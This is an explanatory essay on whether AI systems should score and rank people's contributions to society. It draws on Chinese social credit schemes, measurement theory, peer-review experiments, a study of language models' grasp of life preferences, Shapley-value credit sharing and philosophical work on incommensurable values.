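# Should AI Systems Score and Rank Human Contributions to Society?

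## What does it mean to score a person's contribution to society?

A city of about a million people in northeast China gives every adult resident a social credit score, which is meant to reflect how well they behave towards the community. Residents start with 1,000 points, gain more for volunteering and donations, and lose points for offences. Those who reach the top grade, AAA, get discounts on their heating bills, and the police monitor those who fall to the bottom grade, D. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, researchers who gave the city the pseudonym "Meritown", counted 389 rules in its 2019 rulebook, 124 for good behaviour and 265 for bad. SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a Stanford University research centre's digest of their work, reports that 300 hours of volunteering earn a resident 50 points, the same number a resident loses for abusing a family member.

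A resident who does both ends up with the same score as before. Probably nobody in the city government believes that one act makes up for the other, but the two cancel out because officials score them on a single scale.

Scores like these are common outside China. Passengers rate drivers, universities count how often other scholars cite a researcher, employers use software to rate staff, and language models (the programs behind chatbots) now read and grade people's work. Arguments about such scores depend on a few words that people tend to treat as if they meant the same thing.

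### The basic terms

A person's contribution is the difference their activity makes to the good of others, but people disagree about how to define that good. *Notes to Meritocracy* (Mulligan, 2023) describes a view on which contribution depends on how someone's economic activity affects other people's happiness, not on its value in dollars. The two can differ greatly, since a rich customer will pay more than a poor one for the same relief.

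Merit is whatever a judge thinks deserves credit, whether results, effort, skill, motive or some mix of these. Philosophers usually discuss it alongside desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert breaks a claim of desert into a person, a thing the person deserves, and a basis for deserving it, as when a scholar deserves promotion because of her contributions. Contribution is only one possible basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates accounts based on effort from accounts based on performance, and the two can lead to different conclusions. If one neighbour spends all morning shovelling snow from a single path and another clears the whole street in twenty minutes with a machine, the first deserves more thanks for effort and the second for performance. There is no agreed answer about which of them deserves more overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's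 *Meritocracy* (2023) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that the idea of meritocracy "may have many virtues, but clarity is not one of them".

A score is a number or grade given to a person or their work. A ranking orders people from best to worst, so one person can rise only if another falls. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (Mistreanu, 2018) reported that about 90 percent of residents in Rongcheng, a coastal city with its own points scheme, held an A. Many people can earn the same high score, but a ranking would put half of these residents in the bottom half however well they all behaved.

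A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social science term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Many US school districts estimate this effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. The test scores are the proxy, and inferring a teacher's effectiveness from them requires an assumption.

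### Predicting, measuring and judging

A lender may score people on how likely they are to repay a loan, a warehouse manager on how many parcels they packed, and a committee awarding a civic medal on how much credit they are due. These scores measure different things and can be wrong in different ways.

A prediction can be checked against what happens. A borrower repays or defaults, and after enough loans the lender knows how accurate the forecasts were. But the recorded event is sometimes only a proxy for the one being predicted. COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, and its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police do not arrest everyone who offends, and they arrest unevenly. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites research that questions whether arrest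 tracks offending equally well across races.

Measuring is the tamest of the three activities. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show why. Write $h$ for a person's true height and $\hat{h}_n$ for the $n$-th reading of the ruler:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error of that reading. If the errors lean neither way, the average of many readings closes in on $h$. If they do lean, repetition is no help. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both sexes overstated their height, men more often and by more, so that averaging the self-reports would simply preserve the exaggeration.

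It is doubtful that merit has an $h$ at all. If a thousand judges rated how much credit the neighbour with the shovel deserves, averaging their ratings would give only the judges' average opinion. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is, and that many disputes over how to measure it are really disputes about values. They write only about fairness, but the point seems to apply nearly as well to merit.

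Judging merit also means looking at a person's past. In *Desert and merit*, Miller (1998) describes the puzzles this raises, including why past deeds should determine how we treat someone in the future, and how we could know what people deserve when we cannot observe their thoughts or motives. A lender can ignore both puzzles. Whether a borrower repays out of honour or fear does not affect the lender's returns.

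The confusion starts when people take a score built for one purpose as a measure of something else. Zhima Credit, a service inside the Chinese payment app Alipay, calculates personal credit from spending history and other consumer behaviour. In 2015 its technology director told a magazine that buying diapers would count as "responsible" behaviour, and that playing video games for hours could count against a user. By 2018, as Mistreanu reported, its general manager was insisting that the service did not try to measure character, honesty or moral value. Both statements could be true of the same formula, because buying diapers may well predict repayment without showing whether the buyer is a good person.

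### How a score is made

Someone first has to choose what the score measures. A definition exact enough for a machine to apply is called a specification, and writing one is slow work. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, written for people who build indices, warns that defining the concept and picking the indicators may take two-thirds of the total time. This step also involves the largest value judgment. For example, 67 percent of the political offences in Meritown's rulebook involve petitioning the local government, which is legal and which another city could count as public-spirited.

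The next step is to choose a proxy. Meritown counts hours of volunteering, which are easy to log but only loosely connected to whether anyone was better off. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who wants to measure "employee quality" and uses past salary instead. Anyone whose last employer underpaid them then looks like a worse employee. A larger data set would not fix this kind of error, because more data cannot correct a poor target variable, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

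It is not always clear whether a proxy is a mistake. A US healthcare system used software to identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients cost less than other equally ill patients, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, raises the possibility that the real goal was to cut costs. If so, the problem was the goal rather than the choice of proxy, which is what most people blame.

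Someone must then gather the data. In Jiakuang Majia, a village in Rongcheng, 52-year-old Yang Qiuyun was one of ten "information gatherers". Gan's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes her walking the village every day with pen and paper, writing down what her neighbours gave to the community. People get no credit for a kindness that no gatherer hears about. Automatic records have flaws too. Jacobs and Wallach recount a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which totalled each claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

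Weights turn the separate entries into one total. In the simplest form the score is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

where each $x$ is something on the record and each $w$ is what one unit of it is worth. In Yang's village eight hours spent putting up a basketball hoop earned two points, and the gift of a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445) earned 30. At those rates the television equals 120 hours of labour. Families with a son serving in Tibet got ten points, or 40 hours' worth, for something the son was doing.

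No calculation yields the right weights for different contributions. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for indices that compare countries, states that weights "are essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produced them. Giving every entry equal weight is also a value judgment, and if two entries record nearly the same thing, that thing counts double.

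How marks are combined matters as much as how they are weighted, because adding them lets a high mark in one area make up for a low mark in another. Suppose one resident gets 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and another gets 5 for each. Both average 5, but if we multiply each resident's two marks and take the square root, the first gets 3 and the second still gets 5. Someone who thinks that no amount of volunteering offsets family abuse needs a rule that prevents any offsetting. Meritown has such rules for 71 severe offences, including drunk-driving convictions, which immediately lower a resident's letter grade whatever their points total. Someone decided that the family-abuse rule SCCEI quotes would only deduct points.

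A scoring system also has a scorer, which produces the score, and a threshold, at which the score starts to matter. Fidenza, a town in northern Italy, adopted a points card for council tenants in 2022. According to L'Indipendente's *Il Comune di Fidenza introduce la patente a punti* (2022), each household starts with 50 points and loses its home at zero. A household loses 10 points for a barbecue on the balcony and 25 for putting up a guest without permission, so two such guests use up the whole allowance. Three years without a penalty earn back 5 points. Thresholds also hide differences between scores. In an example from the OECD handbook, a band covers results within 20 percent of the average, so a result 25 percent above average gets the same label as one 300 percent above it.

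Last, someone attaches a consequence. In the Donglai community of Linyi, another Shandong city, residents earn points by cleaning up or helping neighbours, and China Daily's *Virtue credit points spread positive energy* (2024) reports that children needed points to attend the summer charity classes. In Meritown, public servants must earn points each year to stay eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they can earn them only by volunteering, which makes it hard to call the work voluntary. Even accurate scores would not settle whether a town may legitimately attach such penalties and rewards to them. EU law uses the term "social scoring" only for ratings of people over time that lead to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment.

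Only the arithmetic, then, is free of value judgments. The OECD handbook nevertheless holds that the lack of an objective way to set weights need not invalidate an index, provided that the whole process is transparent. That seems right for countries, which employ statisticians who can challenge a score, but a tenant in Fidenza is less able to do so.

### Three kinds of scorer

A points table is a list of rules that people wrote by hand. The result should be the same whether a clerk or a computer applies it, because its writers made the deliberate choices beforehand and left little to decide. Rongcheng's officials see this as a virtue. The deputy director of the credit office told Mistreanu that anything affecting a resident's points needs official documents behind it. The drawback is that the table has no place for facts its writers did not foresee. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*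 describes an assessor who was filling in a form to decide whether a sick person qualified for a state-funded carer. The assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A points table also doesn't remove all discretion. SCCEI notes that many of Meritown's indicators are vague, which leaves local officials room to bend them.

To build a statistical model, people choose the target and supply past cases, and the computer works out the weights. Some models learn to predict an outcome, such as the grades an applicant would get at college. Others learn to copy human verdicts, such as the marks teachers gave to earlier essays. People exercise discretion mostly in choosing what to predict or whom to copy. A model of merit has to learn from somebody's past opinions, because no later event reveals how much credit someone deserved. It may reproduce those opinions using criteria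 that no human would defend. For example, an essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary can match teachers' marks fairly well without checking whether the argument is coherent.

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a person's work or record and returns a score or a verdict. Its owner gives it instructions in ordinary words, perhaps "assess how much this person has done for the neighbourhood", and nobody has to decide in advance how much a contribution such as a basketball hoop is worth. The model can also consider facts that a form has no field for, such as an amputation. People still write the instructions, choose the model and decide what to do with the verdict, but the model weighs one deed against another in each case, and no one has written down how it does so.

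*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) evaluates AI judges using two concepts from measurement theory, reliability and validity. Reliability concerns random error. A judge that gives the same essay a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday is unreliable. Validity concerns systematic error. A judge that always marks longer essays higher may be perfectly reliable but lacks validity because it is measuring length.

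Many of the famous "AI" scoring schemes are just points tables. Meritown's is a list of 389 rules, and Yang kept her village's records by hand. Fidenza's is a schedule of fines. Some of the confusion comes from the press. Mistreanu observed that some Western accounts mixed up the government's plans with private credit services like Zhima, which do use algorithms. The distinction affects what critics should object to. The problem with a 50-point penalty for family abuse is the number, which people chose. Scoring with a language model would still require a value for family abuse, but that value would no longer be written down.

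AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the fit between what a system actually pursues or rewards and what the people it serves want. *On social machines for algorithmic regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) warns against assuming this fit in systems that use scores to steer people, since such a system may serve neither its designer's aims nor the public's. A points table can be misaligned as easily as a language model, and the fit tends to worsen once people start working for the points, a tendency called Goodhart's law.

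## Why would anyone want an AI system to judge merit?

Scores can go wrong at every stage, so the case for AI scoring rests largely on the flaws in how societies already reward people. In a small community, people learn whom to trust from experience and gossip. Zoe Purcell and Jean-François Bonnefon explain in *Would you let a machine score your morals?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2023) that neither works well in a society where someone may deal with hundreds of thousands of strangers.

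Supporters of AI scoring can also argue that pay is a poor measure of contribution, that human judges contradict one another, and that much useful work goes unpaid and unnoticed. Language models have been trained on so much human writing that they may be able to identify what people value. If all of this is true, a language model might assign credit more fairly than markets and committees do.

### Pay and social value

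Some of the good or harm that a job does to other people never shows up in the worker's pay. Economists call this an externality, or spillover. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, gathered estimates of it for eleven skilled professions in the United States, using incomes from 2005. These are the five professions with a spillover other than zero in their main estimates:

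| Profession | Pay, as a share of all US income | Spillover, as a share of all US income | Spillover per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |

The median worker in finance earned $85,000 and the median teacher $43,000, so on these figures pay points in the wrong direction.

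The estimates come from very different kinds of study. For teaching, Lockwood and colleagues took the finding that an extra year of school raises earnings by about 10.5 percent, credited teachers with that gain across the whole economy, and subtracted teachers' pay. For finance, they started with the fees investors pay managers who try to beat the market, subtracted what funds that track the market would charge, and counted the difference as waste. The figure for research is what people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research has given them. The figures for engineering and law are both based on one comparison of economic growth across countries.

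Other choices would have changed the results a lot. A narrower study, which counted only what universities add to the profits of nearby firms, puts the spillover from research at 2.7 percent. The main estimate for management is zero, but it would be −7.7 percent if much of chief executives' pay comes at other people's expense. The estimate for medicine is also zero, because the economists found no study of it. They call their figures "highly uncertain extrapolations".

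The premise probably still holds. Even at 2.7 percent, the spillover from research is one and a half times what researchers earn. But the estimates are of little use for scoring individuals. Lockwood and colleagues assume that every dollar of output in a profession has the same spillover, so within a profession they still measure contribution by pay, and a researcher who earns twice as much as a colleague counts as doing twice as much good. Averages can also mislead about what one more worker adds. 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), a careers charity's guide to the estimates, gives finance as an example of an industry that might do good on average but still do harm by growing.

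A government that believed the figures could also act on them without scoring anybody. In the economists' model, a subsidy for research jobs brings more than 40 times the gains of the best possible income tax. Even that may be too ambitious, because, as Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl warned in an article for general readers, occupations are hard to define when trillions of dollars depend on the definition, and each profession would lobby for a better rate. People would presumably lobby at least as hard over the weights in a score of their own merit.

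### When judges disagree

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of submissions. Its organisers have twice given a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would reach the same decisions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and reviewed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

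Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, reported on the larger repeat in 2021. This time the committees split on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Each accepted about 22.7 percent of the papers, so if both had picked at random they would have disagreed on

$$2 \times 0.227 \times (1 - 0.227) \approx 35.1\%$$

of them. The reviewers therefore got about a third of the way from pure chance to perfect agreement. They did worse at the top. If the conference had accepted only the papers that committees singled out for special presentation, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rank the very best.

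Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, 48 percent of the answers described a paper that could have gone either way. Some authors also put more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had the better reviews, which may have skewed the result.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$ into three parts:

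$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With $b_j$ removed, the shared and personal parts varied by almost the same amount (1.28 and 1.27). So about half of the remaining variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed with each other, about a third of the time.

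A single language model could apply one standard to all 9,122 papers submitted in 2021, which more than 8,000 reviewers could never do. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence argue that varied mistakes may be better than uniform ones, because uniform mistakes shut out the same kind of work every time. Of the 680 rejected papers they traced, 427 had appeared in other venues, and one has since gathered more citations than all but two of the papers the conference accepted. If every venue used the same model, a paper it wrongly rejected would be rejected everywhere.

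This seems to me the best reply to the argument from consistency, but it applies only to people who get several chances. A young researcher with one or two papers can lose a job to bad luck. Cortes and Lawrence suggest a remedy that needs no AI, in which reviewers score rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately and the committee agrees on how to combine the marks. They also found that reviewers' scores correlated somewhat with later citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Citations are a flawed proxy, but the pattern suggests that people are better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

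### Work that nobody pays for

*A Dystopian Future?* (Orgad and Reijers, 2019) collected a debate about social credit in which Jens van 't Klooster, then a fellow at the European University Institute, took the unpopular side. Van 't Klooster argued that critics hold social credit to a moral standard that they never apply to markets. Markets also shape people's behaviour, mostly by rewarding skill at anticipating prices. They seldom give the most to people who work diligently all their lives, and what people have often depends more on what their parents did than on what they did themselves. Philosophers as far apart as John Rawls and Friedrich Hayek concluded that nobody should expect markets to reward virtue, and asked only whether the results were justifiable. Van 't Klooster wrote that social credit "seems to do just fine" by that test.

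Van 't Klooster also claimed that a well-designed system could make Western societies more just. Citizens could decide democratically which behaviour to reward, including behaviour that no one pays for, and set the rewards in proportion. The rating would also predict how people will behave. This last advantage fits poorly with the others, because predicting good behaviour is different from giving credit for it. Van 't Klooster conceded that China's schemes relied on surveillance, had secret rules and offered no appeal, but blamed the political institutions around them rather than the idea of scoring.

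Mirjam Müller, a philosopher, replied by considering care work. Charging a friend for every five minutes of listening would be absurd, so points might be a better way to value such work than a price. But Müller doubted that points would change much. If women went on doing most of the caring, points might make their work visible without making anyone appreciate it more. And if the people who already dominate a society wrote the list of good deeds, the list would reflect what they value.

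John Cheney-Lippold, who studies digital culture, objected that such systems reward virtue only when it produces data, so buying vegetables might be rewarded but smiling at a stranger would not. This objection is especially damaging here because unseen work, by definition, leaves the fewest records. A language model could make sense of a conversation between two friends, but only if somebody had recorded it. To reward more private kindness, a system would have to watch more of people's private lives. Van 't Klooster treats surveillance as a fault of bad institutions, but it looks unavoidable for any system that rewards this kind of work.

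Language models can help with another complaint, that a fixed list of point values ignores circumstances. Jelena Džankić imagined Jack, who sees a woman having a heart attack on the far side of the road. He would lose points for crossing illegally and gain none for helping her, so he would score higher if he kept walking. A language model that read an account of the incident could excuse the crossing and give him credit for the rescue.

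Cristie Ford, a law professor, rejected the comparison with markets. Ford argued that markets exist for exchange and were never meant to give people what they deserve. Ford also argued that China has markets too, so a score there adds a second hierarchy without removing the first. The purpose of markets may matter little to people who depend on them for income, but Ford's second point is hard to answer. Jiahong Chen added that even a democratic government would be tempted to use the points for other ends, such as getting residents to buy local products.

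### What language models know about people's values

A scorer also has to know how people weigh one good thing against another. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model has learned this from human writing. They used 28 short life stories covering work, family, friendships and death. They randomly varied the income and age at death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. Then 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, read pairs of stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves, making 29,748 choices in total. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, was given the same choices. The researchers collected its answers before they published the human results, so it could not have memorised them.

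Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61 percent of the time. The model agreed with a given person more often, about 66 percent of the time when it answered at once and about 68 percent when it reasoned first. This is partly because the model was more consistent. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the model. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people really prefer in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

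Picking the more popular life is easier than knowing how much income a longer life is worth. To measure that, the researchers estimated how strongly each attribute affects choices and took the ratio:

$$\text{value of longevity} = \frac{\text{effect of longevity on choices}}{\text{effect of income on choices}}$$

Careless answers weaken both effects equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. When the model answered at once, it responded 1.84 times as strongly as people did to longevity and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Relative to income, it therefore valued a long life about 45 percent more than people did, though that gap could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued a long life more than twice as much as people did by the same measure, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching how people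 trade longevity against income. This is a drawback in a judge of merit, since people would surely want it to reason before answering.

The study is good evidence that language models have absorbed a lot about what people want, but much weaker evidence that they can judge merit, because nobody asked which of the two people deserved more credit. The answers could easily differ, since most people would rather avoid a life of stress and irregular hours, yet many would give extra credit to a nurse who put up with one. The model's guesses also follow the majority. The researchers estimate that in an average pair 20 percent of people truly prefer the less popular life, and telling the model about a person's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its guesses. Language-model judges also have their own biases. In this study, the order of the stories swayed the model's immediate answers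 about five times as much as it swayed people, and in the opposite direction.

### Would people accept it?

*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2023) reports four experiments on how people feel about AI systems that score moral character from digital traces. In the first, a representative sample of 446 people in the UK considered 17 traits, ten of them moral, such as generosity and racism. On average, 40 percent found it unacceptable for AI to measure the moral traits and 26 percent found it acceptable. For mental health, 49 percent found it unacceptable and 24 percent found it acceptable. People who expected the scores to be good were more willing to accept them.

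Purcell and Bonnefon think that resistance may persist even as the technology improves, because people overestimate how unusual their moral views are and expect AI to do worse with unusual views. In two further experiments, 991 Americans answered 30 questions about their moral views. The researchers sorted them into 16 profiles, according to whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Participants then saw an unlabeled chart of how common each profile was and guessed which bar was theirs. In the first experiment, 88 percent thought their profile was rarer than it was, and in the second, a bonus for correct guesses did not remove the error. In a final experiment, 506 people expected AI to do worse with unusual profiles, and those who believed this most strongly also expected it to do worse with their own.

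Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people feel too special for a machine to score them. Their experiments do show that people misjudge how common their answers are, but 16 profiles capture only broad differences between people. Two people who both score high on care and low on authority may have led very different lives, and a judge of merit would have to assess those lives. So people's suspicion that a machine would miss something important may be sounder than their guesses about how common their answers are.

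The experiments also don't show what people would accept instead. Purcell and Bonnefon asked about AI scoring without specifying a use, such as hiring or dating, and did not compare it with scoring by a human. Some of the 40 percent may object to anyone putting a number on their character, and a more accurate model would not address that objection. Even wide acceptance of AI scoring would not settle who has the authority to do it.

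## Which judgments of merit can be written down as rules?

A blood bank that wants to thank its most frequent donors can find them by counting donations. It has a record of every donation, each one counts equally, and two clerks working separately would produce the same list. Few judgments of merit are so easy to turn into a rule. Sometimes a record is missing. More often somebody has to make a choice that no record could settle, and in a few cases there may be no right answer to write down.

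An exact rule, such as a points table, settles who is entitled to a reward but not whether they deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* explains the difference. People are entitled to something when an institution has a rule that grants it and they meet the rule's conditions, but they can also deserve things that no rule grants. In one of the entry's examples, an athlete trains hard for a long time, and then the organisers call off the competition. No rule entitles her to a chance to compete, yet many people would say she deserved one.

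### Dividing the credit for joint work

A nurse, an engineer and a fundraiser run a mobile clinic that treats 100 patients a week. The nurse alone could treat 20. She could treat 60 with only the engineer, who keeps the van and the equipment working, and 40 with only the fundraiser. The other two could treat nobody without her. How many of the 100 patients should count towards each person's score?

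The natural method is to ask what the clinic would lose without each person. It would lose all 100 patients without the nurse, 60 without the engineer and 40 without the fundraiser. These losses add up to 200, twice the number of patients. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that achieves nothing unless every member takes part. Each member of such a group can truthfully claim credit for the whole result.

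Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed a way round this in *A value for n-person games*, published in 1953. Imagine that the members of the group arrive one at a time in a random order, and credit each of them with the increase they bring on arrival. A person's share is the average of these credits over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as someone's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, person $i$ gets

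$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

where $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ would achieve by itself, $R$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders of $n$ people, and $P_i^R$ is the set of people who arrive before $i$ in that order. Three people can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Nurse | Engineer | Fundraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, engineer, fundraiser | 20 | 40 | 40 |
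| Nurse, fundraiser, engineer | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Engineer, nurse, fundraiser | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Engineer, fundraiser, nurse | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fundraiser, nurse, engineer | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Fundraiser, engineer, nurse | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too (apart from rounding).

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two people who would add the same amount to any group get the same share. Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. And if the group runs two projects, each person's credit for both is the sum of their credit for each. These sound harmless, but choosing them is a judgment about fairness, and people with other aims have chosen differently. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which is about paying creators whose work goes into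 AI-generated content, rejects the Shapley value in favour of the "least core". That rule looks at how much each possible subgroup gets beyond what it could achieve by itself, and makes the smallest of these surpluses as large as possible, so that no subgroup has much reason to leave. The clinic's three staff would do very differently under different rules:

| Rule | Nurse | Engineer | Fundraiser |
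|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| In proportion to what the clinic would lose | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Least core, in its most even version | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The engineer has contributed less than half as much as the nurse under one of these rules and just as much under another, even though everyone agrees about the patients.

The condition that shares add up to the total is also debatable. It has to hold for money, because nobody can pay out more than there is, but it does not have to hold for thanks. If two strangers lift a car together to free a child, the parents will probably thank each of them for the whole rescue.

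Shapley's rule also rewards people for being hard to replace. Suppose a second, equally good nurse joins the clinic, but one nurse is all it needs, so the total stays at 100. The rule now gives each nurse 21.7, the engineer 35 and the fundraiser 21.7. The first nurse's share falls from 56.7 to 21.7 even if she still treats every patient herself. Her new share is useful to a manager deciding whom the clinic can spare, but it is an odd measure of how grateful her patients should be.

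Shapley's rule can also conflict with incentives. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) considers groups that could have pursued a different result from the one they achieved. It proves that Shapley's rule is still the only one that meets the four conditions, but that it is not incentive compatible in this setting, which in general means that people can gain by acting against the rule's purpose. Dropping the condition about adding up separate projects allows incentive-compatible rules, but several qualify, including one that gives equal shares to everyone who had any influence on the result.

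All of these rules except equal shares need facts about groups that never existed. The full calculation uses one figure for each possible group, which means seven figures for three people and 1,048,575 for 20 co-authors. The clinic has only run with all three staff, so the other six figures are guesses, and the staff have an interest in what those guesses are. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) mentions proposals to use the Shapley value to allocate research funding in national evaluations. Somebody would have to estimate what each department or laboratory would have achieved without the others, which seems at least as hard as judging the research.

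### Weighing one good against another

Suppose that credit for joint work is no longer in dispute, and a committee has given three people marks out of ten for care (looking after others) and for discovery (finding out something new). Ana has 9 for care and 2 for discovery, Ben has 6 for each, and Chi has 2 for care and 9 for discovery. If care has weight $w$ and discovery has the remaining $1-w$, their scores are

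$$\text{Ana} = 9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w$$
$$\text{Ben} = 6w + 6(1-w) = 6$$
$$\text{Chi} = 2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w$$

Ana comes first if the weight on care is above 4/7 (about 57 percent), Chi if it is below 3/7 (about 43 percent), and Ben if it is in between. So any of the three can win with the same marks, depending on the weights. If a committee chooses equal weights because they look neutral, Ben wins by 6 points to 5.5. If the committee multiplies the weighted marks instead of adding them, so that a low mark lowers the score more, Ben leads whenever the weight on care is between about 27 and 73 percent.

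The committee could ask the public for the weights, but it would then have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose 60 percent of people give care a weight of 0.7 and 40 percent give it 0.3. The majority would put Ana first and the minority would put Chi first. The average weight is 0.54, which puts Ben first, although nobody surveyed would have chosen him. That might be a good compromise or a bad one, but deciding how to combine the answers is still a value judgment, which the committee was trying to avoid by asking the public.

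Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A fourth person, Dee, who scores 5 for care and 5 for discovery, ranks below Ben whatever the weights are. In *Reason and Justice*, the revised text of a 2016 lecture, Sen argues that sound reasoning can properly stop at this kind of partial ordering. He calls an option "maximal" if no other available option is better, which is a weaker condition than being the best. Ana, Ben and Chi are all maximal, but Dee is not. A committee with one medal could reasonably give it to any of the three, but it would have no grounds for telling the other two that they had contributed less.

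### Goods with no common scale

Arguing about the right weights assumes that there is some rate at which care trades against discovery. Some philosophers doubt that every pair of goods has one. Their best-known example, from Joseph Raz, concerns someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form:

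1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

In Derek Parfit's version, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary award. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. The Second Poet is not necessarily better than the Novelist, but a single score would force the judges to rank them that way. If neither the First Poet's score nor the Novelist's can be higher, the two must be equal, say 80 each. Any higher score for the Second Poet, such as 81, is then also higher than the Novelist's.

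Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Others, such as John Broome, think the cases are vague, in the way that it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Elsewhere, she gives the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, who she thinks can be compared in creativity even though neither was more creative and they weren't exactly equal. In a series of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, we would eventually reach one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks it implausible that one small step could turn a pair we can compare into a pair we can't, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

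The disagreement matters for AI scoring. If the obstacle is ignorance, a judge who knew more might find the right order, and a language model that has read every poem and novel in the competition might be that judge. If the cases are vague or on a par, more reading won't help, because there is no precise order to find.

People trade such goods every day, but this doesn't show that what they choose is better than what they give up. Parents give up time with their children for higher pay, and a health service that spends money on nurses has less for research. Researchers can even estimate the rate of exchange, as the study of life stories did for income and longevity. These trades show that people can choose sensibly between very different goods. On Sen's view, a choice is justified as long as nothing else on offer is better, so people can choose well without any exact rate. When a health service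 hires ten nurses instead of a research team, it is deciding what it needs this year, which doesn't show that nurses deserve more credit than researchers.

Raz also thought that some trades would damage what people are trading. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, they are refusing to put companionship and money on one scale, not just judging companionship to be worth more, and that refusal is part of what makes them capable of that kind of relationship. Chang objected that this makes the lack of a common scale depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The objection seems fair, but a points scheme has to work among people who do take part in them, and many would take offence at a list of points for looking after a husband or wife.

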